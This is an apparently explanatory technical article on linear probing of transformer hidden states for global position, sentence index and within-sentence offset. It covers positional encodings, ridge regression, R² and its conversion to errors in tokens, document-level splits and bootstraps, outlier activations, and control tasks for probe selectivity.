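# Linear probing of positional and segment structure in transformer hidden states

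## Hidden states, token order and linear probes

Linear probing is a method for finding what information a neural network's internal activations carry. A researcher runs text through a trained language model, saves the vectors it computes for each word, and fits a linear regression from those vectors to some property of the text. If the regression predicts well on new text, the vectors encode the property in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Some of this work studies position, including how far into the document a word is, which sentence it belongs to, and how far into that sentence it comes.

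### Tokens, layers and attention

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a machine translation system. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's vector in an embedding table, so every "the" in a document starts with the same vector.

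The vectors then go through a stack of layers. The original transformer had six layers in its encoder and used 512 numbers per token; a mid-sized model of the GPT-3 type has 24 layers and uses 2,048. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which applies the same small network to every token separately. Both parts add their output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it (a residual connection), and a normalization step keeps the numbers in range. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state, also called the residual stream at that layer. Because each layer adds to the vector, information added early can stay there until a later layer cancels it.

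Attention works as follows. From each token's vector the model computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, using three learned matrices. Token $i$ scores every token $j$ by a dot product, a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

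where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in separate attention heads with their own matrices.

The formula doesn't depend on the positions of $i$ and $j$, so each query is still compared with the same keys after the tokens are shuffled. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves this by stacking the token vectors as rows of a matrix and shuffling them with a permutation matrix $P$. Queries, keys and values become $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$, so the score matrix $S$ becomes $PSP^\top$. Softmax works row by row and commutes with the shuffle, so the output is $P\,\mathrm{softmax}(S)\,P^\top P V$. Since $P^\top P$ is the identity, this is the old output with its rows shuffled. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, so the property holds for the whole stack.

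A transformer without positional encodings or a causal mask cannot distinguish "the cat chases the dog" from the bag of words {the, the, dog, chases, cat}, an example from *Position Information in Transformers* (Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze, 2021). The two occurrences of "the" start with the same vector and attend to the same set of tokens with the same weights, so their hidden states are identical at every layer and no probe can determine which came first.

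Lacking information about order is a severe handicap in practice too. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a model to fill in blanked-out words without any information about order. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it must choose among, was 147, compared with about 4 with any of three standard positional encodings.

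### Positional encodings

The oldest remedy is to add a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. In the learned version, the model has a second lookup table with one row per position, and training adjusts the rows along with everything else. GPT-3 does this. Vaswani and colleagues mostly used a fixed formula, in which dimension pair $i$ of the vector for position $pos$ contains

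$$\sin\!\left(pos/10000^{2i/d}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\left(pos/10000^{2i/d}\right)$$

with $d$ the size of the vector. They also tried learned vectors and got nearly identical results. The slowest of these sine waves takes around 60,000 tokens to complete a cycle, so over the first few hundred tokens it is very nearly a straight line in $pos$. A linear readout of position is available from the start.

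However, the relative positions of words often matter more than their absolute positions. In an example from Dufter and colleagues, adding "Suddenly," before "the cat chased the dog" shifts the position of every word in the original sentence but doesn't change the relation between cat and dog. Relative encodings therefore supply the distance between two tokens, usually by adding a number to the attention score. ALiBi, one common scheme, lowers the score in proportion to the distance. The T5 model learns a separate bias for each range of distances, with narrow ranges for nearby tokens and wider ranges for distant ones.

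Su, Lu and colleagues took another route to relative position in *RoFormer* (2021), with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), it is now the most common strategy for standard multi-head attention. RoPE cuts each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in the plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The derivation in EleutherAI's *rotary embeddings* (2021) writes each pair as a complex number, so that turning becomes multiplication. With a query $q$ at position $m$, a key $k$ at position $n$, and a turn of $\theta$ radians per token:

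$$\left(q\,e^{im\theta}\right)\overline{\left(k\,e^{in\theta}\right)} = q\,\bar{k}\;e^{i(m-n)\theta}$$

The dot product is the real part of this, and it depends on the positions only through their difference, $m-n$. Each pair rotates at its own speed. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, give the standard range as one radian per token for the fastest pair down to about a ten-thousandth of a radian per token for the slowest. In the fastest pair, a query at position 7 rotates by 7 radians and a key at position 5 rotates by 5, a difference of 2 radians. Positions 107 and 105 give the same difference.

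Of these methods, only the added vectors write position into the hidden state directly. They are part of the sum that the first layer receives, and the residual connections carry them upward. Biases and rotations change the attention weights, but what attention then adds to the hidden state is a mixture of values, and neither a score bias nor RoPE touches the values. *Shortformer* (2020) states the principle for a related design, which adds position vectors to queries and keys only: if the values contain no explicit position, the layer's outputs contain none either. This is also why RoPE has to act afresh in every layer. (There are exceptions. The early relative scheme of *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) could add distance vectors to the values as well.)

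Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer of the language model Gemma 7B that uses RoPE's fast rotations to attend to the previous token. Its attention weights depend entirely on position, but it copies information about the previous token into the hidden state without recording either token's position.

Relative methods can still introduce positional information into hidden states indirectly, however. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) report that a linear probe accounts for up to half of the variance in global position in a model with only relative biases, although they also write that relative methods leave no persistent positional trace in hidden states. One plausible source of this information is the edge of the text. The first token has no neighbours on its left, so the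 same biases distribute its attention differently from a middle token's.

### Encoders and decoders

In the attention described so far, every token can attend to every other. A model built this way is an encoder. BERT is the classic example, and Lequeu and colleagues study small models of the same family. Decoders generate text from left to right, so they need a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model enforces the mask by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The 2017 translation system had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. GPT-3, Llama 3 and Gemma are decoder-only models.

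*Transformer Dissection* (2019) shows that the causal mask breaks the symmetry in the proof above. The first token can attend only to itself, while the tenth can attend to itself and the nine tokens before it. A decoder can therefore learn position even without positional encodings, which is why Lequeu and colleagues used encoders to compare encodings. A good position score from a decoder may come from the encoding, the mask, or both, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

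The mask also keeps later text out of a token's hidden state. This affects which positions a decoder could represent even in principle.

### Four coordinates for one token

Take the text "The dog barked. The cat ran up the tree." and suppose that each word and each full stop is one token. Counting from zero, the coordinates are:

| Token | Global position | Segment index | Local offset | Segment progress |
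|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| barked | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| . | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| The | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| ran | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| up | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| the | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| tree | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| . | 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The token "up" has global position 7, the count from the start of the text. Its segment index is 1 because it belongs to the second sentence and segments are counted from 0. That sentence begins at position 4, so the local offset is 7 − 4 = 3. For segment progress, Lequeu and colleagues divide the offset by the segment's length minus one, so that the last token has a value of 1. The sentence has seven tokens, including the full stop, so the segment progress of "up" is 3/6 = 0.5.

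The encodings described above supply global position or distances between tokens, but none of them marks sentences. To represent the segment index, a model has to detect sentence boundaries from the words and punctuation and keep some kind of count. In the survey by Dufter and colleagues, the scheme closest to supplying a segment index gives each token one vector for its block of text and another for its place within the block, but the blocks have a fixed length and ignore where sentences end.

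Segment progress depends on text to the right of the current token. An encoder at "up" can attend to the final full stop. A decoder cannot, and the tokens it has processed don't determine whether the sentence ends with the next token or runs on for thirty more, so its hidden state can at best carry an estimate of segment progress.

The table also shows two shortcuts that could help a probe score well. Global position and segment index rise together, so anything that predicts one partly predicts the other. A full stop always has progress 1, so a probe could learn that value from the token's identity without any information about position.

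### The linear probe

A linear probe for one of these coordinates is the function

$$f(h) = w^\top h + b$$

where $h$ is a token's hidden state at one layer, $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ a constant. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on some documents, usually with a penalty on large weights, and scores the predictions on others. A separate probe for each layer shows where in the network the quantity becomes readable and where it fades. Nor does the target have to be something the model was trained to output: *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in code, gives the number of lines in a program as an example.

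Layer-by-layer probing goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* studies image classifiers and compares probes to thermometers placed throughout the network. Like a thermometer, a probe should measure the model without changing it, so the model must stay frozen. Fitting a probe means adjusting its weights to reduce prediction error. If the model's weights were adjusted too, the model would learn to represent the answer in a form the probe could use, and the score would reflect the new training and reveal little about the original model. Alain and Bengio therefore blocked the error signal from passing from the probe into the model. Haviv and colleagues similarly argue that their position probes are valid because fitting them gives the language model no information about where its tokens are.

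Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, and found that the probes' error rate fell at almost every step, from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block they measured. A layer computes its output from its input alone, so it cannot add information about the image. Later layers instead make the existing information easier for a linear function to extract, which is all a linear probe measures. When a probe fails, the quantity may be absent, or it may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

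The same paper contains an early warning that a probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. On a small, untrained digit-recognition network with random weights, the probe's error fell from 8% on the input to 2% on the network's features. Alain and Bengio also worried that a probe might fit even random labels in layers with millions of features.

### An early position probe

In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) ran what amounts to a linear probe for global position, before transformers existed. They wanted to know how a translation system stops at the right length. Their model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a set of memory cells at each step.

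They began with a toy network of four cells that had to copy strings of the letters a and b. One cell acted as a counter. It dropped by about 1 with each letter the network read, so a string of seven letters could leave it at −6.99, and it rose by about 1 with each letter the network wrote. When it reached zero, the network ended the string. Because the steps were not exactly 1, the network could miscount very long strings, and it wrote 27 b's when given 28.

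They then trained an English-to-French system on 12 million sentence pairs, with two layers of 1,000 cells each. At each token the encoder read, they recorded the cell values and the number of tokens read so far. Although the paper's title refers to translation length, the regression predicted this running count. Over 143,379 observations, a least-squares fit on all 1,000 cells in a layer had an R² (the share of the count's variance explained by the predictions) of 0.990 for the first layer and 0.981 for the second. In the second layer, the best single cell had an R² of 0.894, and the best set of ten that they found had 0.958. No cell was a clean counter like the one in the toy network.

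Shi and colleagues mention no held-out data, which would be a serious gap in a smaller study but hardly matters here. With 1,000 weights and so many observations, pure noise would give an R² of about 0.007, or somewhat more because tokens from one sentence are not independent. The evidence that the system uses this count to decide when to stop is weaker. In a sample sentence, two of the most predictive cells moved back up as the translation grew, and the probability of stopping jumped at the end from 0.0001 to 0.998. But in the full-sized system, Shi and colleagues only observed these cells and did not change their values to see whether the translation would come out longer or shorter.

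## Ridge regression and the meaning of an R² score

Position probes usually include a penalty on large weights, which makes the method ridge regression. Lequeu and colleagues joined WikiText articles into 500 documents of 512 tokens each, fitted each ridge probe on 400 of them and scored it on the other 100.

### Preparing the hidden states

The hidden states saved after one layer form a matrix $X$ with a row for each token and a column for each dimension. For Lequeu and colleagues' three baseline models, $X$ has 204,800 rows and 720 columns on the training documents. A vector $y$ holds the quantity to predict. For global position, they divide the token's index by 512, which rescales the weights but leaves R² unchanged.

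The next step is to centre the data by subtracting each column's mean from $X$ and the mean target from $y$. Hastie (2020) explains in *Ridge Regularization* that the penalty should normally not apply to the constant $b$, and centring removes $b$ from the problem. Researchers often also divide each column by its standard deviation, because a dimension with small values otherwise needs a larger weight to have the same effect and is therefore penalised more. The means and standard deviations should come from the training documents alone. Barenholtz (2026) follows this rule in every cross-validated analysis in *World Properties without World Models*, a study of how much probes can read from plain word vectors.

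### Why whole documents go on one side of the split

Suppose one document discusses a harbour from token 200 to token 260. If the researcher shuffles all tokens before splitting them, most of the harbour tokens land in the training set, and the probe can learn to associate harbour vocabulary with positions near 230. It will then do well on the harbour tokens in the test set without using any positional information. If the whole document is in either the training set or the test set, this association doesn't help the probe predict positions in the test set.

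The way the data is split can change which layers score best. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) used ridge regression on the hidden states of GPT2-XL to predict brain scans of people reading short passages. The early and late layers predicted best with shuffled splits, but the middle layers did when each passage was kept whole. Across layers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Under shuffled splits, the hidden states also predicted the scans less well than features that encoded only which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were. The change in which layers score best is worrying for position probes, because their main result is often the curve of scores across layers.

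A bad split can lower a score too. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of near-identical pairs with opposite labels. Splitting it row by row gave an accuracy of 0.244 at one layer, well below chance, while keeping each pair together gave 0.56.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, recommends splitting the data at its highest level, which is the article when one long article fills several inputs. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) reports an R² of 0.91 for a least-squares probe but calls the figure optimistic because windows from one sequence could fall on both sides of the split.

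### The ridge penalty

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize the squared error plus a penalty:

$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2, \qquad w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

With $\lambda = 0$, ridge regression is ordinary least squares. The dimensions of a hidden state are strongly correlated, so some eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ are close to zero, and inverting the matrix turns noise in the training data into large weights. Adding $\lambda I$ raises every eigenvalue by $\lambda$. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that the inverse then exists even if $X^\top X$ is not invertible.

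The singular value decomposition, $X = USV^\top$, shows what the penalty does to the predictions. It breaks the cloud of hidden states into perpendicular directions (the principal components, if the data are centred), and $s_j^2$ is the total squared spread along direction $j$. Hastie writes the fitted values as

$$\hat{y} = \sum_j u_j\,\frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2 + \lambda}\,(u_j^\top y)$$

Ridge regression multiplies each direction's least-squares contribution by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a direction with $s^2 = 100$ keeps 100/101 of its contribution, or about 99%, and a direction with $s^2 = 1$ keeps half.

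Because $s^2$ is a sum over tokens, it grows with the amount of text. With 204,800 training tokens, a direction with a variance of 1 has $s^2 = 204{,}800$ and keeps 99.5% of its contribution at $\lambda = 1{,}000$. With the same penalty, a direction with a variance of 0.001 keeps only 17%. A value of $\lambda$ is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tokens and the scaling, and a heavy penalty will first remove a faint position signal in a low-variance direction.

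The ridge penalty matters most when there are few training samples per dimension. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used plain least squares to read the difference between successive numbers in a list, with 4,500 training samples and 4,096 dimensions. If the predictors were normally distributed, the expected squared error on new data would be about 11 times that of the best possible linear probe. Hidden states are not normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide. Still, a ridge probe could probably achieve a higher R² than the reported value of over 0.8 in the better layers.

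To choose $\lambda$, the researcher divides the training documents into groups, for example five. For each candidate value, the researcher fits the probe five times, each time on four groups, and measures its error on the fifth. The researcher then picks the value with the lowest total error and refits the probe on all the training documents. For transformer activations, Barenholtz tried 29 values from 0.01 to 100,000, using an efficient form of leave-one-out cross-validation. This method suits data with one hidden state per person or place. In running text, it would leave out a single token while its neighbours stayed in the training set, which favours too small a penalty.

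Liu and Dobriban (2019), in *Ridge Regression*, show that ordinary K-fold cross-validation is biased when used to choose $\lambda$, and propose a simple correction. With hundreds of rows per column, the bias should hardly matter. Picking the best layer by its test score is a more common cause of inflated probe scores. Barenholtz instead chose layers using validation data taken from the training set.

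### R² on held-out documents

On held-out tokens, R² compares the probe's squared errors with those of a predictor that ignores the hidden states and always guesses the training mean:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than always guessing the mean scores 0. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, point out that the score has no lower limit. A least-squares fit with a constant term cannot do worse than the mean on its own training data, since setting all the weights to zero would give the mean, but on new data it can. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, probes for the coordinates of places did worse than the mean, with R² between −0.94 and −0.22 for the transformers and averaged word vectors. Chowdhury and colleagues got negative scores when they tried to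 read a number from the wrong token. With so few samples per dimension, a target with no linear relation to normally distributed predictors would score around −10.

When documents have equal length, the training and test means are identical for global position, but they differ for segment index because some documents have more sentences than others. The R² score also depends on whether the researcher pools the squared errors across folds before dividing or averages a separate R² for each fold. Feghhi and colleagues pool the errors, as Hawinkel and colleagues recommend. In a pooled score for segment index, documents with many short sentences count for more because their targets cover a wider range.

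### From R² to tokens

Rearranging the definition gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss in which large misses count heavily:

$$\text{typical error} = \sigma_y\sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

A probe's root-mean-square error is $\sigma_y\sqrt{1-R^2}$, where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the target. For positions spread evenly over $L$ tokens, $\sigma_y$ is $\sqrt{(L^2-1)/12}$, or about 148 tokens when $L = 512$. At that length, an R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of about 15 tokens, and 0.95 to about 33. Lequeu and colleagues' probes for global position score as high as 0.99 and, in the last layer of the model with added position vectors, as low as 0.24. The lower score corresponds to an error of about 129 tokens, only 13% less than the error from always guessing the middle of the document.

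Small differences in R² matter near the top of the scale because the typical error is proportional to the square root of 1 − R². A reported R² of 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995 before rounding, which corresponds to a typical error between 18 and 10 tokens.

The spread of the target depends on the length of the input, so the same error in tokens gives a higher R² on longer inputs:

| Input length | Standard deviation of position | R² if the typical error is 15 tokens | Typical error if R² is 0.99 |
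|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 37 | 0.84 | 4 |
| 512 | 148 | 0.99 | 15 |
| 4,096 | 1,182 | 0.9998 | 118 |

A probe with an R² of 0.99 on 4,096-token inputs is much less precise, in tokens, than one with an R² of 0.84 on 128-token inputs. Within a 20-token sentence, an error of 15 tokens would give an R² of about −5.8. Comparing scores across context lengths requires converting them to errors in tokens, and even then the longer input may be a harder task.

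A probe can also get a high R² from coarse information when the target has a wide range. If a predictor assigns every token in a 512-token document the midpoint of its 64-token block, its R² is 0.984, although its predictions contain no information about the order of tokens within each block. Barenholtz found something similar in probes that predict historical figures' year of death from Llama-2-7B. On data covering nearly 2,800 years, the R² was 0.78 and the median error was 95 years. Within a century, the predictions barely followed the true order (a correlation of 0.12).

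### Absolute error and classification accuracy

Mean absolute error is the average distance, in tokens, between the predicted and true positions. Because it doesn't square the errors, a few wild predictions affect it less than they affect R². Always guessing the middle of a 512-token document gives a mean absolute error of 128 tokens.

Reporting mean absolute error alongside R² can show how the errors are distributed. Chowdhury and colleagues asked Llama 3.1-8B itself to continue lists of numbers between 0 and 999, and its answers had a mean absolute error of 4.3 and an R² of 0.9958. If the correct answers were spread evenly over that range, this R² would imply a root-mean-square error of about 19. Normally distributed errors would give a root-mean-square error of only about 5.4, or 1.25 times the mean absolute error, so most answers must have been very close and a few far off.

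Some researchers treat each position as a separate class instead. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) trains a linear classifier with 300 position classes. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) classifies items by which of 20 places in a list they occupy, so chance accuracy is 5%. A miss by one token lowers accuracy as much as a miss by 200. The predictions of a regression with an R² of 0.99 over 512 tokens would round to the right position less than 3% of the time if the errors were normally distributed.

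A classifier can also do well where a regression does poorly, because it has separate weights for each position. If a model arranged 512 positions evenly around a circle, a linear classifier could tell them all apart, but a linear regression on the circle's two coordinates would have an R² of only about 0.61. Accuracy suits questions about exact lookup, such as which item comes fourth. R² together with an error in tokens is more informative for a running measure of how far into a text a token is.

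### Uncertainty over documents

The 51,200 tokens in 100 test documents of 512 tokens each are not independent samples. An odd layout or unusual subject may cause similar prediction errors on hundreds of tokens in the same document. Neighbouring tokens also share most of their context.

Anglin uses a standard formula from survey statistics to measure the effect of this clustering. The variance of an average grows by a factor of $1 + \rho(B-1)$, where $B$ is the number of items per cluster and $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. With 512 tokens per document and a $\rho$ of only 0.05, the factor is about 27. The 51,200 tokens therefore give an average about as precise as 1,900 independent tokens would, and a confidence interval that accounts for the clustering is about five times wider than one that assumes independence.

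The cluster bootstrap gives an interval for R² without an estimate of $\rho$. The researcher draws 100 documents from the test set with replacement, keeps every token of each drawn document, and recomputes R². After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. To compare two layers, the researcher uses the same draws for both and computes the difference in R². *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026) resamples whole documents 4,000 times. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) also resamples whole documents, for 4,303 search queries about 1,508 documents, and estimates that resampling single queries would overstate the effective sample size about threefold. A position probe has far more tokens per document than that study has queries per document, so resampling single tokens could overstate the effective sample size by much more.

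With very few documents, even this method understates the uncertainty. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Resampling only the test documents also treats the probe as fixed. To include variation from the choice of training set, the researcher has to refit the probe on different training samples.

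Averaging over random seeds is no substitute for drawing new data. Lequeu and colleagues average five runs, but if the seeds only reshuffle the same 500 documents, the runs share most of their data. *Shifting Mechanisms* could generate new prompts, so it drew fresh training and test sets for each of its eight repeats. The spread across those repeats therefore reflects the choice of prompts.

### Very large activations at the first token

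Squared error makes a fit sensitive to extreme values, and hidden states contain some. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few values in LLaMA2-7B's hidden states reach about 2,000, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. These extreme values always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token. They barely change with the text, and the largest in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

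If one such dimension has a value of 2,500 at the first token of each document and around 0.2 elsewhere, a weight of 2 tokens per unit would shift the prediction for an ordinary token by 0.4 tokens and the prediction for the first token by 5,000. Least squares will not assign such a weight, even if the ordinary values carry useful information about position, unless another outlier dimension can cancel the 5,000-token shift. That cancellation is fragile, because an error of 1% in a new document moves the first token's prediction by 50 tokens. A single prediction that is off by 5,000 tokens, out of 51,200 predictions, would lower R² by 0.02.

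The outlier also helps the probe slightly. It marks position 0 almost perfectly, but this accounts for less than 1% of the variance in position.

Standardizing the columns doesn't solve the problem. The outliers raise the dimension's standard deviation to about 110, and dividing by it shrinks the ordinary values to about 0.002. The probe would need a very large weight to use those values, which the ridge penalty discourages. Ridge barely shrinks the coefficient along the outlier direction, because $s^2$ is very large there.

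The effect also appears and disappears with depth. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) show in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early blocks add the large values, the residual connections carry them through the middle of the network, and a few late blocks cancel them. A probe's score might jump where the values are added or cancelled because the regression became harder or easier, even if the positional information did not change. The problem will be worse in some models than in others. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) find in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that a learned gate on the output of attention greatly reduces the first token's dominance in hidden states.

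The simplest remedy is to leave the first token, and any other outlier tokens, out of both the fit and the score. Another is to divide each token's vector by its root-mean-square size, as *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) does before computing its covariance statistics. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, no single value can then exceed 64. This division discards the vector's length, but most current models apply a similar normalization to the hidden state at the input to each block. The researcher should also check which token comes first. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a pipeline accidentally added the start-of-text marker twice for a Mistral model, and removing the duplicate changed both the selected layer and the probe's score.

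## Controls, baselines and selectivity

A probe can reach a high R² on held-out documents for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned. The probe may have learned the task from its own training examples, using the hidden states only to identify each token. Training it on random labels measures how much it can learn this way. It may also depend on a correlated variable, as when a probe for sentence number relies on global position. A baseline built from that variable alone shows how well it predicts the target. Finally, the signal may come from the architecture and exist before any training, which can be tested by probing an untrained network.

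### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed the standard test of whether a probe learns the task itself. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. A probe can solve this task only by identifying the word from its hidden state and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

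They probed ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, with 39,832 training sentences. The results for its first layer, in percent, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

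The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Most of its extra capacity went into memorization, which is a good argument for linear probes, although the linear probe also memorized a lot.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6 against 97.2) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe there owes some of its accuracy to word identity.

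The reasoning behind control tasks assumes that hidden states cannot encode random labels, so any success on the control task must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this assumption by repeating the control task on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset weights. If control accuracy came only from the probe, resetting the weights should not have changed it. Accuracy fell from 48.75% to 35.76% for a linear probe and from 69.58% to 45.71% for a probe with hidden layers. A third method, which trains a prefix that makes GPT-2 output the label, fell from 74.48% to 7.66%. Control accuracy therefore also depends on the representation. Words are easier to tell apart in a trained model, which makes random word labels easier to learn.

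This can make selectivity misleading. On the trained model, the prefix method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points. But judged by accuracy with real tags on the reset model, it learned the least by itself. It scored 13.14%, barely more than the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, while the other two methods scored 38.84% and 47.89%.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two properties of a word's place in the sentence's grammar, at every training checkpoint of both models it examines. The random labels depended only on the word's identity, which a linear probe can easily recover, whereas the real labels depended on context. The negative scores therefore don't show that the models lacked grammatical information. Selectivity on both properties rose steadily during training.

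### Error reduction and shuffled targets

A regression needs a different formula because it has errors instead of an accuracy. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, shuffled the targets among the examples, refitted the probe, and averaged the error over ten shuffles. They then computed

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

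A probe scores 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it matches its control, and below 0 if it does worse. The linear probes for city coordinates scored between 0.36 and 0.56, depending on the model. A probe for country populations, fitted to static word vectors, scored −0.24.

A probe with a large error can still score well on this ratio if its control's error is even larger. On that population task, GPT-2 had the largest error of the six models but the best linear score, 0.37, because its control error was unusually high. Papers also differ in how they present the ratio. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) uses the same formula with mean squared error and calls it selectivity, while *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) gives the probe's error as a percentage of the control's, so 100% means no improvement.

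If the control probe does no better than guessing the mean, its mean squared error equals the variance of the target, and the error reduction equals R². Using root-mean-square errors gives a lower error reduction for the same result. For example, an R² of 0.99 becomes an error reduction of 0.90.

In position probing, the control probe usually ends up predicting the mean. A shuffled target has no relation to the hidden states, so a least-squares fit with $d$ dimensions and $n$ tokens can only fit noise. Its $R^2$ is about $d/n$ on the training data and about $-d/n$ on held-out data. The probes of Lequeu and colleagues use 720 dimensions and 204,800 training tokens, so $d/n$ is about 0.0035. The ridge penalty brings the held-out $R^2$ even closer to zero.

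Published results fit this arithmetic. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports R² values close to 1 before shuffling and close to 0 after. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) runs a similar test to rule out a linear map flexible enough to fit any target. Such a map is a reasonable concern when there are nearly as many dimensions as samples. With 4,096 dimensions and 4,500 samples, least squares would account for 91% of the variance of a shuffled target in the training data. When tokens outnumber dimensions by hundreds to one, however, the R² after shuffling is known in advance to be close to 0.

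A shuffled target cannot reveal whether a probe relies on a correlated variable. Suppose a probe for segment index actually relies on global position. Shuffling the segment indices across all tokens destroys their relation to both the hidden states and global position, so the control score drops to about zero and the probe looks perfectly selective.

### A random number for each position

The closest analogue of a random tag for each word is a random number for each position, such as 0.8 for position 17 and −1.3 for position 18 in every document. A model that represents position very well can fail this control, even though it seems like the natural one for a global position probe.

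To see why, write the hidden state of a token at position $i$ as $h = p_i + e$. Here $p_i$ is the average hidden state at that position over many documents, and $e$ is the remainder, which depends on the text. Stack the averages as the rows of a matrix $P$, with one row for each of $L$ positions and one column for each of $d$ dimensions. A probe with weights $w$ fits a set of position labels $r$ exactly, on average, if $Pw = r$. When the rows of $P$ are linearly independent, this equation has a solution whatever the labels are:

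$$w = P^\top (PP^\top)^{-1} r$$

With 512 positions and 720 dimensions, the rows can be linearly independent. If they are, the probe can fit random numbers as well as it fits the true positions.

If a model's average vectors at three positions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), a linear probe with weights (0, 1, 2) recovers the position exactly, and one with weights (5, −2, 9) also exactly recovers the arbitrary control labels 5, −2 and 9. If a second model encodes the same positions as the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, a linear probe still recovers the position exactly, but the best linear fit to the control labels has an R² of only 0.13. The control task therefore makes the second model's probe look selective and the first model's look unselective, even though both recover position exactly.

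The result depends on several conditions:

- There can be no more positions than dimensions, or one more if the probe has a constant term. With more positions than that, random numbers still get a partial fit, with an R² of at most $d/(L-1)$ on average. For 4,096 positions and 720 dimensions, this is 0.18.
- The averages must be clearly distinct. If neighbouring positions have almost the same average vector, separating their labels takes large weights, which amplify $e$ and which the ridge penalty discourages.
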